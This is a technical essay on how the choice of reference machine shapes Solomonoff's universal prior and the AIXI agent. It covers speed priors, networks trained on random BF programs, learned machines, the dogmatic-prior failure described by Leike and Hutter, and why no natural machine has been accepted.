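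The narrow class's one advantage for an agent is that it gives permanent traps no prior weight, because the random $\theta$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 with probability one and so no percept ever becomes impossible. The class therefore meets the condition for Leike's favourable result about agents that can recover from their mistakes, although the agent must still look far enough ahead.

### Priors with a time limit

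We can instead keep a universal machine and limit its running time, as the AIQ test does. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a version of Solomonoff's prior that admits only programs of at most $L$ bits, runs each for at most $s$ steps and stops the output at $n$ symbols:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{\substack{p\,:\,\ell(p) \le L\\ U^s(p) = x*}} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U^s(p)$ is what $U$ has printed after $s$ steps. The sum is finite, so a computer can evaluate it, and it approaches the full prior $M_U(x)$ as the limits grow.

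A strict limit ignores every program that runs even one step too long. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, reduces the weight of slow programs gradually. Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter studied a version in 2016 that divides each program's usual weight by the time $t(p,x)$ it takes to print $x$:

$$S_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Running every program for 1,000 steps is enough to compute $S_U(x)$ to within 0.001, because programs that take longer contribute at most 0.001 in total. There are only finitely many programs to try, since a program can read at most 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps.

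No computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, so the speed prior, which is computable, must fail on some of them. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on universal prediction, discusses this limitation and notes that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already raised it against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

A prior that penalises slow programs still depends on the machine. On $U_{\text{bad}}$, a one-bit program prints the million random bits in about a million steps, so the speed prior gives them a probability of about $2^{-21}$. On $U_{\text{nice}}$ the probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}020}$, because the program is a million bits long and takes just as much time. The ratio between the two probabilities is almost the same as without the speed penalty. The dogmatic prior for "do nothing" also persists, since checking for disobedience takes only a few steps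 and printing zeros afterwards is faster than continuing most simulations. The indifference proof still works if reversing an action takes as long as leaving it alone.

Running time adds another way for a prior to depend on the reference machine. A machine with one tape can need about $n^2$ steps for a task that takes a machine with two tapes about $n$. The two speed priors can then differ by a factor that grows with $n$, whereas the invariance theorem guarantees that ordinary universal priors stay within a fixed factor of each other. Measured in bits, however, the difference grows slowly, since a factor of a million is only about 20 bits.

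### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues use a time-limited prior to train neural networks. They generate random programs, run them, and train a network to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The network has no access to the program, so predicting as well as possible requires weighing all the programs that could have produced the output so far. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same predictions as the prior.

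"Learning Universal Predictors" used a variant of BF called BrainPhoque. It omits BF's input instruction, which the programs don't need, leaving seven instructions, and its cells take 17 values. The sampler draws each instruction only when the program reaches it, so it doesn't generate code that never runs. It also ignores unmatched brackets, so every program is valid. Each program had 200 cells of memory and 1,000 steps in which to print up to 256 symbols. The paper reports training five kinds of network in three sizes, for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences each.

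Larger networks generally predicted better, and all of the networks had losses below an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's ideal predictor. The bound is loose, so this doesn't show that any network matches the ideal. In a separate test on data from random context trees, where the best possible predictor is known, large transformers and large LSTMs (an older type of network) matched that predictor.

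Training on BrainPhoque also made transformers slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, all algorithmic problems such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. But their predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 256 symbols they had trained on.

Only about one program in 5,000 printed anything irregular, so about 13,000 of the 64 million training sequences would have been irregular.

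In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to execute random programs step by step in a small language called MicroPy. The trained network then runs programs written by people, including one for binary multiplication. Since the program is part of the network's input, the correct answer does not depend on any prior over programs.

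### Whether another language would have changed the results

BF's design clearly affects what a program can do in 1,000 steps. BF has no instruction for copying a cell. The loop `[->+>+<<]` copies one by counting it down to zero while counting two others up. Each round takes nine steps, so copying the value 16 takes about 145 steps. A language with a copy instruction could produce other outputs within the same limit, but Grau-Moya and colleagues did not repeat their experiment in an unrelated language.

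The paper also contains a theorem about drawing programs for a universal machine $U$ with unequal probabilities. If these probabilities are computable, every finite beginning of a program has positive probability, and that probability shrinks to zero as the beginning gets longer, then the resulting prior is exactly the ordinary Solomonoff prior of some other universal machine $V$. Adjusting the sampler in this way therefore has the same effect as changing the reference machine.

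Grau-Moya and colleagues filtered out programs with boring outputs and fitted a new sampler to the rest, which chooses each instruction according to the previous two. The share of interesting outputs rose from 0.02 to 2.5 per cent. They had not yet retrained their networks on the new data when they published, so the effect on prediction was unknown.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) compares training on programs written by a network with training on programs drawn from a fixed prior. One network writes programs in a language like BF with ten extra shorthand instructions, and a second network learns to predict their output. The first is rewarded for programs whose output would help the second learn more of what it has recently been learning. Cowsik and colleagues trained other networks on programs from the fixed prior, which draws every instruction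 in the same language with equal probability.

With the fixed prior, predictions of real text, images and music improved much more slowly as computing power increased. The networks trained on it also showed little ability to learn a new task from examples. A sample of 164 million programs from the fixed prior contained no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences, while the program-writing network had found all four by round 512.

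If we ignore the limits on program length and running time, the theorem implies that the two ways of drawing programs correspond to two universal machines. The results are therefore good evidence that the choice of reference machine matters a great deal at a practical scale, although they come from small networks with fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers trained neither network on real data, but they used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

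The best source of training data also depended on what the networks had to predict. Artificial grammars, which generate nested phrases like those of a language, gave better results than the learned programs on text and code but worse results on images, music and speech.

Some of the benefit does not require a programming language. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters through neural networks with random weights and trained a transformer on the result. The transformer predicted six simple datasets better than chance without training on any of them, and larger models did better. Bloem's models and test data differ from those of Grau-Moya and colleagues, so the results do not show which source of data is better. He also had to choose the size of the random networks and the distribution of their weights.

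Training on real data as well can make up for an unsuitable machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their machine need not give much probability to the tasks people care about. Li and Teng analyse what happens if a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data comes from a chosen family of tasks. If training leaves a gap of $\eta$ bits between the network and the ideal mixture, the average extra error on those tasks is at most of order

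$$\log_2\frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{\eta}{\lambda},$$

however rare the tasks are under the machine's own prior. With $\lambda = 1/8$ this is $3 + 8\eta$, compared with the $c + 4^c\eta$ they obtain for a change of machine with a $c$-bit compiler. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) goes further and searches for data-generating programs, written in Python, that prepare a transformer for a particular dataset.

These experiments show that a universal machine can be practical even if no one has justified it as a prior. Researchers chose BF because it is easy to sample, and they can keep, adjust or replace it depending on how well their networks predict real data. But AIXI needs its prior before it has any data, and it has to choose actions, which none of these networks do. Choosing a machine because it works well on real data also builds knowledge of the world into the prior.

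## Machines that encode or learn knowledge of the world

The criteria for a natural machine were meant to keep arbitrary preferences out of the prior. Solomonoff (2009) recalls in *Algorithmic Probability* that he long considered the prior's dependence on the reference machine a serious flaw and looked for something objective to replace it. By 2009, however, he called this dependence a "desirable feature", because the choice of machine lets a forecaster encode prior information. On this view, the best machine is one on which the actual world is simple.

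### Bias as prior knowledge

Prior knowledge matters most when data are scarce. Solomonoff gives the example of a person who has crossed a street twice without an accident. Counting past cases would put the risk at zero, which is absurd, so a sensible estimate has to come mainly from what the person knew beforehand. A conventional statistician uses such knowledge when deciding which models to consider. Solomonoff's method considers every computable model, so the knowledge has to go into the models' weights, which depend on the reference machine.

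Building the right knowledge into a reference machine tightens the error bound, which is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true source of the data. If the knowledge shortens that program from 1,000 bits to 100, the bound falls by 90%. But giving some worlds more weight leaves less for the rest, so built-in knowledge helps only if the actual world is among the favoured ones.

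### Putting known data first

Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to add background knowledge $y$ without redesigning the machine. The first gives $y$ to the machine as an extra input and weights each environment $\nu$ by $2^{-K(\nu \mid y)}$, where $K(\nu \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ when given $y$. This suits a partial theory we already trust. The second puts $y$ in front of the sequence we want to predict, as if the predictor had observed it, which suits records of earlier observations. They regard the two methods as nearly equivalent in theory.

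They also argue that putting $y$ first makes the choice of machine much less important. The choice matters only for short sequences, and a sequence that begins with a lot of background knowledge is never short. In the extreme case, $y$ could contain all of science. A bound on future errors supports the argument. After $n$ observations,

$$\sum_{t=n+1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid x_{1:n}] \;\le\; \bigl(K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\bigr)\ln 2 + O(1),$$

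where $\mu$ is the true environment and $h_t$ measures the distance between the predicted and the true probabilities at step $t$. Suppose the data consist of the million-bit image from their earlier example, repeated for ever. Before the first image, the bound on the total error is about 693,000. After it, a program for the rest of the sequence only has to copy what came before, so the bound on all remaining errors is small.

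The bound limits how many errors remain but not when they happen, which leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose $y$ has $n$ bits, and let $\rho$ be a predictor that copies the universal mixture $\xi$ for $n$ bits and then predicts only zeros. The mixture $0.99\rho + 0.01\xi$ is universal, by the mixing result of Leike and Hutter. Since $\rho$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions throughout $y$, the weight of $\rho$ is still 0.99 at the end of $y$, however long $y$ is. Describing $\rho$ takes little more than specifying $n$, which is only about 40 binary digits long even for a trillion bits of data. The predictor resembles Goodman's "grue", with the switch date set to the present. The argument therefore works only if nobody chose the machine with the length of $y$ in mind.

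It also applies only to the ideal prior. One computable predictor can succeed on a sequence on which another fails, so two practical approximations can keep disagreeing no matter how much data they share.

### Learning as a change of machine

Updating a universal prior on data gives another universal prior, so we can describe learning as a change of reference machine. Take a universal monotone machine $U$ and some data $y$. Define a machine $U_y$ that runs its program on $U$, waits until $U$ has printed $y$, and then prints whatever $U$ prints next. If the output of $U$ departs from $y$, $U_y$ prints nothing. The same programs then contribute to both sides of

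$$M_{U_y}(x) = M_U(yx) \quad \text{for every non-empty } x.$$

So a forecaster who starts on $U_y$ with no data makes the same predictions as one who started on $U$ and has seen $y$, apart from a constant factor that cancels when we compare continuations. $U_y$ is also universal. Some string $e$ makes $U$ print $y$ and then run the program that follows $e$, so $U_y(ep) = U(p)$ for every $p$.

The construction also works for agents if the new machine first feeds $U$ the agent's past actions. An AIXI that uses the new machine and starts with no history acts like an AIXI that uses $U$, already has the whole history, and has the same time left.

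The compiler criterion does not distinguish a machine that encodes knowledge from one that encodes random bits. If $y$ has a complexity of a million bits, $U$ and $U_y$ need compilers of about a million bits for each other, because anyone with either compiler and the length of $y$ could reconstruct $y$. By this measure $U_y$ is stranger than $U_{\text{bad}}$, which is far from an ordinary machine in only one direction, even if $y$ is an encyclopaedia.

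Anyone who uses $U_y$ must not present $y$ to it again as new evidence, because that would count $y$ twice. If $y$ is ten 1s in a row, for example, counting it twice would multiply the odds of "always 1" against a fair coin by $2^{20}$ instead of $2^{10}$.

### Learning a machine from rewards

*Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) proposes learning a reference machine on which both the environment and good policies have short programs. The environment cannot be simple on every reference machine, so Sunehag and Hutter treat Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as an instruction to find a machine on which the environment is simple, rather than as a claim about the world.

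Let $R(p)$ be the return of program $p$, meaning the total discounted reward it earns when it runs as a policy. If coin tosses supply the program, the expected return on machine $U$ is

$$J(U) = \sum_p 2^{-\ell_U(p)} R(p),$$

where $\ell_U(p)$ is the length of $p$ on $U$. A machine on which good programs are short has a high $J$. Sunehag and Hutter replace $U$ with a new machine $U'$ if

$$\sum_p 2^{-\ell_U(p)} R(p)\, \ell_{U'}(p) \;<\; \sum_p 2^{-\ell_U(p)} R(p)\, \ell_U(p),$$

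where $\ell_{U'}(p)$ is the length of $p$ after translation for $U'$. Both sides are weighted sums of program lengths, in which a program counts for more if it is likely on $U$ and earns a lot.

Every such change raises the expected return. To see why, let $q(p) = 2^{-\ell_U(p)} R(p)/J(U)$. These numbers add up to 1, so

$$\log_2 \frac{J(U')}{J(U)} = \log_2 \sum_p q(p)\, 2^{\ell_U(p)-\ell_{U'}(p)} \;\ge\; \sum_p q(p)\bigl(\ell_U(p)-\ell_{U'}(p)\bigr) > 0.$$

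The middle step uses Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). The last step follows from dividing the condition for the change by $J(U)$.

For example, suppose there are only two programs. $A$ has 1 bit and earns 0.2, while $B$ has 2 bits and earns 0.8, so the expected return is 0.3. On a machine that swaps their lengths, the weighted sum falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the rule accepts the swap, and the expected return rises to 0.45. If $A$ earned 0.5 instead, the weighted sum would rise from 0.65 to 0.70, so the rule would reject the swap even though the expected return would rise from 0.45 to 0.525. The rule never lowers the expected return, but it can miss an improvement, and the proof does not show that repeated changes lead to the best machine.

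Nobody can compute sums over all programs, so in practice the method needs a sample. The programs can come from any source, but random code is usually useless, and Sunehag and Hutter want to use programs that people have already written. Once these have been run and their returns recorded, testing a new machine only requires measuring the programs' lengths when translated for it. The new machine might turn a routine that many good programs contain, such as matrix multiplication, into a single instruction. If that instruction has a 10-bit code, it can save hundreds of bits each time a program uses it. It takes up 1/1,024 of the available codes, so the codes for other instructions become slightly longer, which adds only about 1.4 bits to a program with 1,000 of them. Sunehag and Hutter see the same process in the development of programming languages and scientific vocabulary.

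So far the method has learned only about policies. If $R$ is the expected reward under AIXI's mixture, it still depends on the second machine that defines the mixture, and Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of this machine is arbitrary. They therefore run each program in the real environment instead, and record what happens and how much reward the program receives. The environment must be reset after every run, like a game that can be restarted, so that all programs start from the same situation.

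The reset also removes the danger of a dogmatic prior. For any given policy, a varied sample will contain programs that deviate from it. If deviating is fatal, it ends only that run and learning can continue, which is impossible for an agent with a single life.

A learned machine also becomes more specialised with each update. The ideal update makes the new probability of each program proportional to its old probability times its return. If $A$ starts out twice as probable as $B$ and they earn returns of 0.5 and 0.8, then after ten updates $B$ is 55 times as probable as $A$. This is a disadvantage if the world changes and $A$ becomes the better program. Sunehag and Hutter note that animals often just choose each action in proportion to the reward it has brought them. They suggest that natural environments may be too uncertain and changeable for a stronger preference for the most rewarded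 actions to help.

### Built-in space and physics

A designer could also write knowledge of the world into the machine by hand. Legg and Veness considered this for their AIQ test. They warn that a complex machine could make bizarre environments the most likely, so it should closely resemble the real world. Each kind of challenge would then come up in the test about as often as it does in reality. As a compromise, they suggest a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. They chose the much simpler BF because realistic machines are much harder to develop. A realistic machine would also sacrifice part of what they value in the Legg-Hutter score, its basis in mathematics and computation rather than a human standard.

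Built-in physics might weaken the dogmatic threat to an agent. Suppose a program normally describes an arrangement of objects, and the machine computes how they move. A world in which the agent loses all future reward as soon as it does anything would then need a physical mechanism, such as a guard who watches the agent, and describing the guard would take many bits. To remain universal, the machine would also need an escape code after which it runs arbitrary programs. With a 40-bit escape code, worlds outside the built-in physics would together start with at most about a trillionth of the total weight, too little for a threat from one of them to have much influence.

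But this protection lasts only while the physics predicts well, and elementary physics predicts weather and people poorly. If some arbitrary program predicts the agent's observations better by one bit per second, it offsets the length of the escape code in 40 seconds, and the agent then relies on the unprotected part of its prior. Better physics would delay this. One could go further and use the exact laws of the universe as the machine, but we know those laws only through induction, which itself needs a prior.

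### Fears that past data do not correct

Obeying a dogmatic prior for a lifetime does not weaken it. A new reference machine built from the agent's lifetime of experience would therefore contain the original threat of punishment for disobedience, along with everything the agent has learned.

Legg and Veness expected agents as powerful as AIXI to score well on any reference machine if they could train on sample environments before the test. Leike and Hutter's later result shows that this is not always true. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior follows a particular policy because it believes that deviating would probably end all future reward. It also follows that policy during training, as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a tiny reward, and therefore starts the test with the same belief.

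Background knowledge can even lead an agent to expect a punishment that does not exist. Rathmanner and Hutter say that weighting environments by $K(\nu \mid y)$ should intuitively never make convergence worse, because a program can always ignore $y$ and so no environment becomes more complex. But $y$ may shorten a false hypothesis more than the true one. Suppose the true hypothesis takes 30 bits with or without $y$, while a false one drops from 200 bits to 20 because $y$ describes it. The odds shift from $2^{170}$ to 1 in favour of the truth to $2^{10}$ to 1 against it. A forecaster will recover from this if the data distinguish the two hypotheses. But a library used as $y$ will contain many descriptions of terrible punishments for disobedience, and if the false hypothesis is one of these, the agent may never risk disobeying to test it.

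### Learning from other agents

Records of other agents can cover actions that the agent itself has never tried. Their effect depends on how they enter its history.

Suppose an agent with the exact dogmatic prior watches footage of a thousand people who press a forbidden button and come to no harm. The footage does not weaken the agent's belief in the threatening environment, because as long as the agent itself obeys, that environment predicts the footage just as well as the ordinary mixture does.

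The footage would weaken a less contrived fear. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.98 to "the button ruins everyone who presses it", 0.01 to "the button ruins only me" and 0.01 to "the button is harmless". The footage rules out the first hypothesis, which leaves the other two with a weight of 0.5 each. The expected reward from pressing the button was at most a hundredth of the maximum, and now it may be as much as half. Unfortunately, the remaining fear, that the button ruins only the agent itself, is easy to program. The interface puts the agent's actions on a separate tape, so a program can single them out without describing the agent or its body.

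A designer could instead enter the record as if it were the agent's own past, with the other person's actions on the action tape. If that person departed from the prescribed policy and later received a reward, the record rules out the threat, and the threat's weight drops to zero. But this assumes that the other person's body and surroundings were the same as the agent's. The record can also mislead if the other person knew something it leaves out. For example, a doctor who gives a drug only to patients who look strong produces a record in which the drug seems safe for everyone. The method also does not remove a threat that starts only after the record ends.

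Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, moves further from AIXI by replacing reward maximisation with a form of imitation. His agent uses a universal mixture over programs that generate complete histories of actions and observations. It treats its own actions as interventions, so it infers nothing about the world from choosing an action and learns only from the world's response. Ortega's example is a person learning to cook beside a chef from smells, browning and the chef's brief corrections. He reports that, in an averaged sense, the agent can depart far only finitely many times from what the world would have produced in its place.

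Such an agent does not compare the values of obeying and disobeying, so Leike and Hutter's argument does not apply to it directly. But its universal mixture still requires a reference machine, and if that machine is badly chosen, "finitely many" could be a very large number.

### Choosing the knowledge and the starting machine

If $y$ is to contain all of science, someone must decide which books and measurements to include, how to encode them, and how to handle disputed results. These choices are acceptable if a prior is meant to express personal experience, as Solomonoff holds, but they are more of a problem for an intelligence test, because two laboratories using different $y$ could each find their own agent more intelligent.

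Each of these methods also needs a machine to start from. We define $U_y$ in terms of $U$ and measure $K(\nu \mid y)$ on $U$. Sunehag and Hutter's procedure starts with a given machine and improves it. Even a physics engine needs a language for describing the objects in it.

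## Why no candidate has been accepted

In 2009 Hutter ranked 28 open problems in universal induction and intelligence. He put identifying natural machines first for difficulty, and second for both importance and the time it would take. He wrote that a solution would remove one of the two most important criticisms of algorithmic information theory.

Another problem on Hutter's list was whether AIXI depends on its horizon, its sets of actions and observations, and its universal machine. He ranked it last for importance and 24th for difficulty. He discussed the machine under the other problem, so the low rank partly reflects the remaining parameters. Still, he described the lack of a natural machine as a source of unknown constants in theorems, not as a danger to an agent. Six years later, Leike and Hutter showed how badly the wrong machine can misdirect AIXI. They cited Müller's attempt to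 find a natural machine and wrote that "no answer is in sight".

### No agreed test of success

Hutter's list opens with a remark by the mathematician Richard Bellman that in some parts of mathematics, even stating a problem precisely is a major difficulty. The search for a natural machine has this difficulty because nobody has said what a proof that a machine is natural would have to show.

Hutter ranked only one problem as more important, and that problem can be stated precisely. AIXI is not computable, so when two AIXI agents play against each other, each lies outside the class of environments that the other considers. The problem is to find a class that contains its own optimal agents, and any proposed class can be checked against that condition. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student who works on AIXI, announced a new paper on this "grain of truth" problem in August 2025. Hutter also asked whether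 Solomonoff's method can learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before it when the other bits are incomputable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov published theorems about such sequences in 2026. The same small field has therefore kept working on hard problems from Hutter's list when a proof could settle them, which is the best evidence that the lack of a test for reference machines is a large part of why none has been accepted.

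A preference for simple hypotheses cannot serve as the test, because every prior over infinitely many programs has one. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 0.001 or more, because the total cannot exceed 1. Every program beyond some length therefore has a probability below 0.001, and the same holds for any other positive threshold. This is true even of a prior that favours longer programs up to a million bits, or one that shuffles its probabilities among the programs at random.

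### Theorems that hold for every machine

Most theorists have not needed to choose a reference machine because, as McQueen and Müller note, they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Hutter likewise defines AIXI for "any reasonable U" without explaining what "reasonable" means.

In his exchange with McQueen, Müller applies this practice to Boltzmann brains. Some cosmological models predict that random fluctuations will assemble vast numbers of brains with false memories, far more than there are ordinary observers. If so, we should apparently expect to be such brains and to disintegrate shortly. Müller replies that an observer should expect ordinary experiences next, however many of these brains exist, because the brains' surroundings are chaotic and the resulting experiences compress badly. He claims only that ordinary experiences are much more probable than chaotic ones,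 so he does not have to choose a machine. The conclusion can still fail for an observer whose state contains little information, since a suitable machine could then make the chaotic experiences more probable.

There has been little demand for a natural machine, even since it became clear in 2015 that AIXI has no invariance theorem, because much of the later work changed the agent instead of the machine. The theorems for Thompson sampling and for Kim and Lee's AIQI rely on exploration and hold for a wide range of priors, as does Lattimore's earlier theorem for BayesExp. Leike and Hutter themselves end their paper by asking for better definitions of optimality. This shift doesn't explain why those who did look for a natural machine failed to find one.

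### Why experiments have not decided the matter

A predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. If two machines have 200-bit compilers for each other, their predictors' losses differ by at most 200 bits on any sequence, or 0.0002 bits per symbol over a million symbols. Nobody can compute either predictor exactly, so an experiment comparing them has to use approximations. An approximation that adds only 0.001 bits per symbol to the loss adds 1,000 bits in total, five times the largest possible difference between the two predictors.

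Shorter sequences can show larger differences per symbol. But someone has to select the sequences, and every finite string is simple on some machine, so the selection largely determines which machine does best.

Some comparisons are still possible despite these obstacles, and Cowsik and colleagues found large differences between two priors. But such an experiment measures how well a prior suits our world, not whether it was fair before any data arrived. A natural machine is supposed to provide a prior that is fair in that sense.

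For agents, an obvious experiment is to repeat the AIQ test on a machine unlike BF, as Legg and Veness suggested. This would take only some programming and computer time, since every quantity it needs is computable. If nobody has done it, lack of interest is a better explanation than uncomputability.

### Proposals designed for strings

The work that uses lambda calculus, Lisp and small Turing machines to measure complexity does not involve an agent, so it could not have revealed an indifference prior or a dogmatic prior.

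No proposal described so far includes a proof that AIXI avoids both failures on a particular universal machine. Agents that have some protection get it from other sources, such as a human explorer, a reset after each run or a narrower class of environments. No proof could rule out every kind of failure, since Orseau showed that AIXI falls short in some computable environment whatever universal prior it uses.

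A proof might be feasible for a single decision. Suppose an AIXI has a finite lifetime and researchers have worked out what programs with a total weight of $1-\delta$ do over that lifetime. They then know the value of each possible first action to within $\delta$. If the best action's value exceeds the next-best action's by more than $\delta$, they know which action AIXI will take first.

Later decisions are harder. After a history $h$, the uncertainty grows to as much as

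$$\frac{\delta}{\xi(h)},$$

because the agent divides all remaining weights by the probability of what it has seen. If the history contains 30 unpredictable bits, $\xi(h)$ is about one in a billion, and $\delta$ must be smaller still. No finite survey of programs can cover every history, so a full proof would need a theorem about how threats are distributed among all programs. It would also need a definition of a threat that spares reasonable caution, which brings back the problem of the missing test.

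### A small field

Leike and Hutter cite only one paper, by Müller, as an attempt to settle the choice of reference machine. Müller later built a theory that does not need a preferred machine, and by then Solomonoff had come to see the freedom to choose a machine as an advantage.

The field is active. Wyeth lists twenty posts between July 2025 and August 2026. Some announce a website and reading groups for AIXI research, a third symposium on algorithmic information theory and machine learning, and the launch of AIXI Labs. Other titles concern safety, utility functions and an algorithm for mixing computable measures. No title mentions the choice of reference machine. This is weak evidence that the topic is not among the field's priorities, since a post may discuss a question that its title leaves out.

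Other recent works disagree on whether there is a problem to solve. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names the dogmatic prior as a case in which AIXI fails, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) regards the universal prior as well founded. Low effort may well have slowed the search, but the other explanations partly account for that low effort. A researcher has little reason to spend years on a problem that most theorems avoid and that has no agreed standard for a solution.

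### Whether convergence excuses the choice

Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually answer the charge that its prior is arbitrary by saying that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. If two priors assign probability zero to the same events, then under either prior, their predictions about the whole future will converge with probability one as both are updated on the same data. This means that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero. The theorem applies to universal priors, once they are converted into proper probabilities, because any two of them differ by at most a constant factor.

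The theorem sets no deadline. However many green emeralds we have examined, some universal prior still expects the next one to be blue.

Another complaint is that nobody can compute the prior. The standard reply is that we can use computable approximations to it. This reply is hard to combine with the earlier one, because approximations need not converge with one another.

As a crude example, let $p$ give half its weight to a fair coin and half to "always 1", let $p'$ give half to a fair coin and half to "always 0", and suppose that every observed bit is 1. After twenty bits, $p$ gives probability close to one that the next bit will be 1. The first bit rules out "always 0", so $p'$ gives probability one half to each later bit forever. As the data accumulate, the probability under $p$ that all future bits are 1 approaches one, while under $p'$ it remains zero. More shared data therefore drive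 the two towards complete disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to such a split.

A serious approximation would include far more than two hypotheses, but by Putnam's argument it would still give probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may leave out different sequences. The defender therefore has to choose between ideal priors that converge but nobody can run, and practical ones that may never converge.

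In 2019 the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg compared Putnam's argument with Solomonoff's method and concluded that the argument holds. He also noted that predictions are harder to approximate than $M_U(x)$ itself. A program can approach $M_U(x)$ from below, so its estimates never get worse. But a prediction is the ratio of two such numbers, so its estimates can rise and fall, and although they eventually settle, nobody can tell when.

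Defenders could admit only approximations that agree about what is impossible, which would restore convergence. But these would all rule out some computable sequence before seeing any data, which a universal prior was meant to avoid. Defenders could also raise the limits on program length and running time as data arrive. But if a program sets the limits and every prediction takes finite time, the procedure is still a single computable predictor, so there is some computable sequence it fails to predict.

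A more philosophical answer is that a forecaster holds the ideal prior and uses approximations only to report it. It is unclear what could make this true of a physical system whose behaviour depends entirely on a computable procedure. Solomonoff later accepted that a prior expresses the forecaster's own assumptions. Those who share this view avoid the dilemma, but they have given up the claim that the prior is objective.

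The convergence argument fails for AIXI even with the ideal prior. This is because an ordinary universal prior and a dogmatic one can give the same predictions for everything the agent observes while it follows the policy the dogmatic prior favors, but different predictions for what would happen if it deviated.

### Whether there is a natural machine to find

Some vague ideas have eventually received exact definitions. Hutter, writing about intelligence, gives energy and temperature as examples. A closer example is the computable function, which Church and Turing defined in very different ways in the 1930s. Their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. Perhaps a similar insight will lead to an exact definition of naturalness. Müller's proof does not rule this out, because it covers only rules that rank machines by how they emulate one another.

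Church's and Turing's definitions of computability are equivalent because each system can translate the other's programs, and the length of the translation doesn't matter. For a reference machine, length is what matters, and even Tromp's two closely related languages give different lengths. Independent definitions that agreed on lengths would be good evidence for a natural machine, but nobody has produced them so far.

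Others think that no natural machine exists. McQueen and Müller compare the encoding of an observer's state to the coordinates in general relativity, which label events but do not affect any prediction. The comparison makes this view plausible, but unlike a change of coordinates, a change of machine can make AIXI take the opposite action. If there is no natural machine, the designer of an agent still has to choose one and defend it on practical grounds.

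### Whether an ordinary language is close enough

A third position is that the search is unnecessary because any sensible language will do. The strength of this argument depends on the compiler lengths.

| Programs written in | Run on | Compiler length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Lambda calculus | at most 130 |
| Lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | at most 617 |
| BF | Python | about 2,400 |
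| Python | BF | hundreds of thousands |

The first two figures are Tromp's bounds from 2006, and the others are rough estimates. A BF interpreter takes about 300 characters of Python, or 2,400 bits. A Python interpreter needs thousands of lines even in a convenient language, and it would be longer in BF. Two thousand lines of 30 characters come to 480,000 bits. Compression would reduce this figure, and a cleverer construction might reduce it further.

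These numbers support the third position for prediction from plentiful data. A compiler of 500,000 bits adds at most about 350,000 to the bound on total error for a deterministic sequence. A camera that records a megabit per second produces 500,000 bits in half a second. Not all of those bits help distinguish the hypotheses, but a few days of video would leave a wide margin. But if a medical trial with 200 patients yields one bit per patient, even the 2,400 bits between BF and Python could outweigh all the evidence from the trial.

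Action depends on how environments compare with one another. Let $\Delta_U = K_U(\nu) - K_U(\rho)$ be the number of extra bits that environment $\nu$ needs compared with environment $\rho$ on machine $U$. Applying the invariance theorem to each environment gives

$$|\Delta_U - \Delta_V| \le K_U(V) + K_V(U).$$

For Tromp's two languages the right-hand side is 747 bits, so if one environment is simpler than another by more than that in lambda calculus, it must also be simpler in combinatory logic. For smaller gaps, the bound doesn't rule out the opposite order. On the programs given earlier, the environment that rewards action 1 was only 64 bits simpler in lambda calculus than the one that rewards action 0, so combinatory logic could reverse their order. For Python and BF, the gap would have to exceed hundreds of thousands of bits for the bound to guarantee the same order in both languages.

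A better argument for ordinary languages does not rely on compiler lengths. If an agent has only ever pressed left, we can turn any program that fits its history into a threat by adding a line that prints zero rewards forever once the agent presses right. In Python this line might take 40 characters, or 320 bits, so the threatening version has $2^{-320}$ times the weight of the original. The ratio stays the same for as long as the agent presses left. A line that promises full reward for pressing right is about as long. These threats are far too improbable to influence AIXI. The dogmatic machine is dangerous because it reduces the extra bits a threat needs from hundreds to almost none.

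This makes it plausible that AIXI would not be dogmatic on an ordinary language, but does not prove it, because shorter programs may produce the same threat. Short programs can also produce threats by accident. For example, a Python program that looks up the agent's action in a table stops with an error if the table has no entry for that action. If enough of the surviving programs stop this way when the agent first presses right, AIXI may never try it.

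Sampling could partly answer how common such programs are. The AIQ test already samples BF programs, and a similar sample could show what fraction of the programs that fit a history of left presses stop at the first right press.
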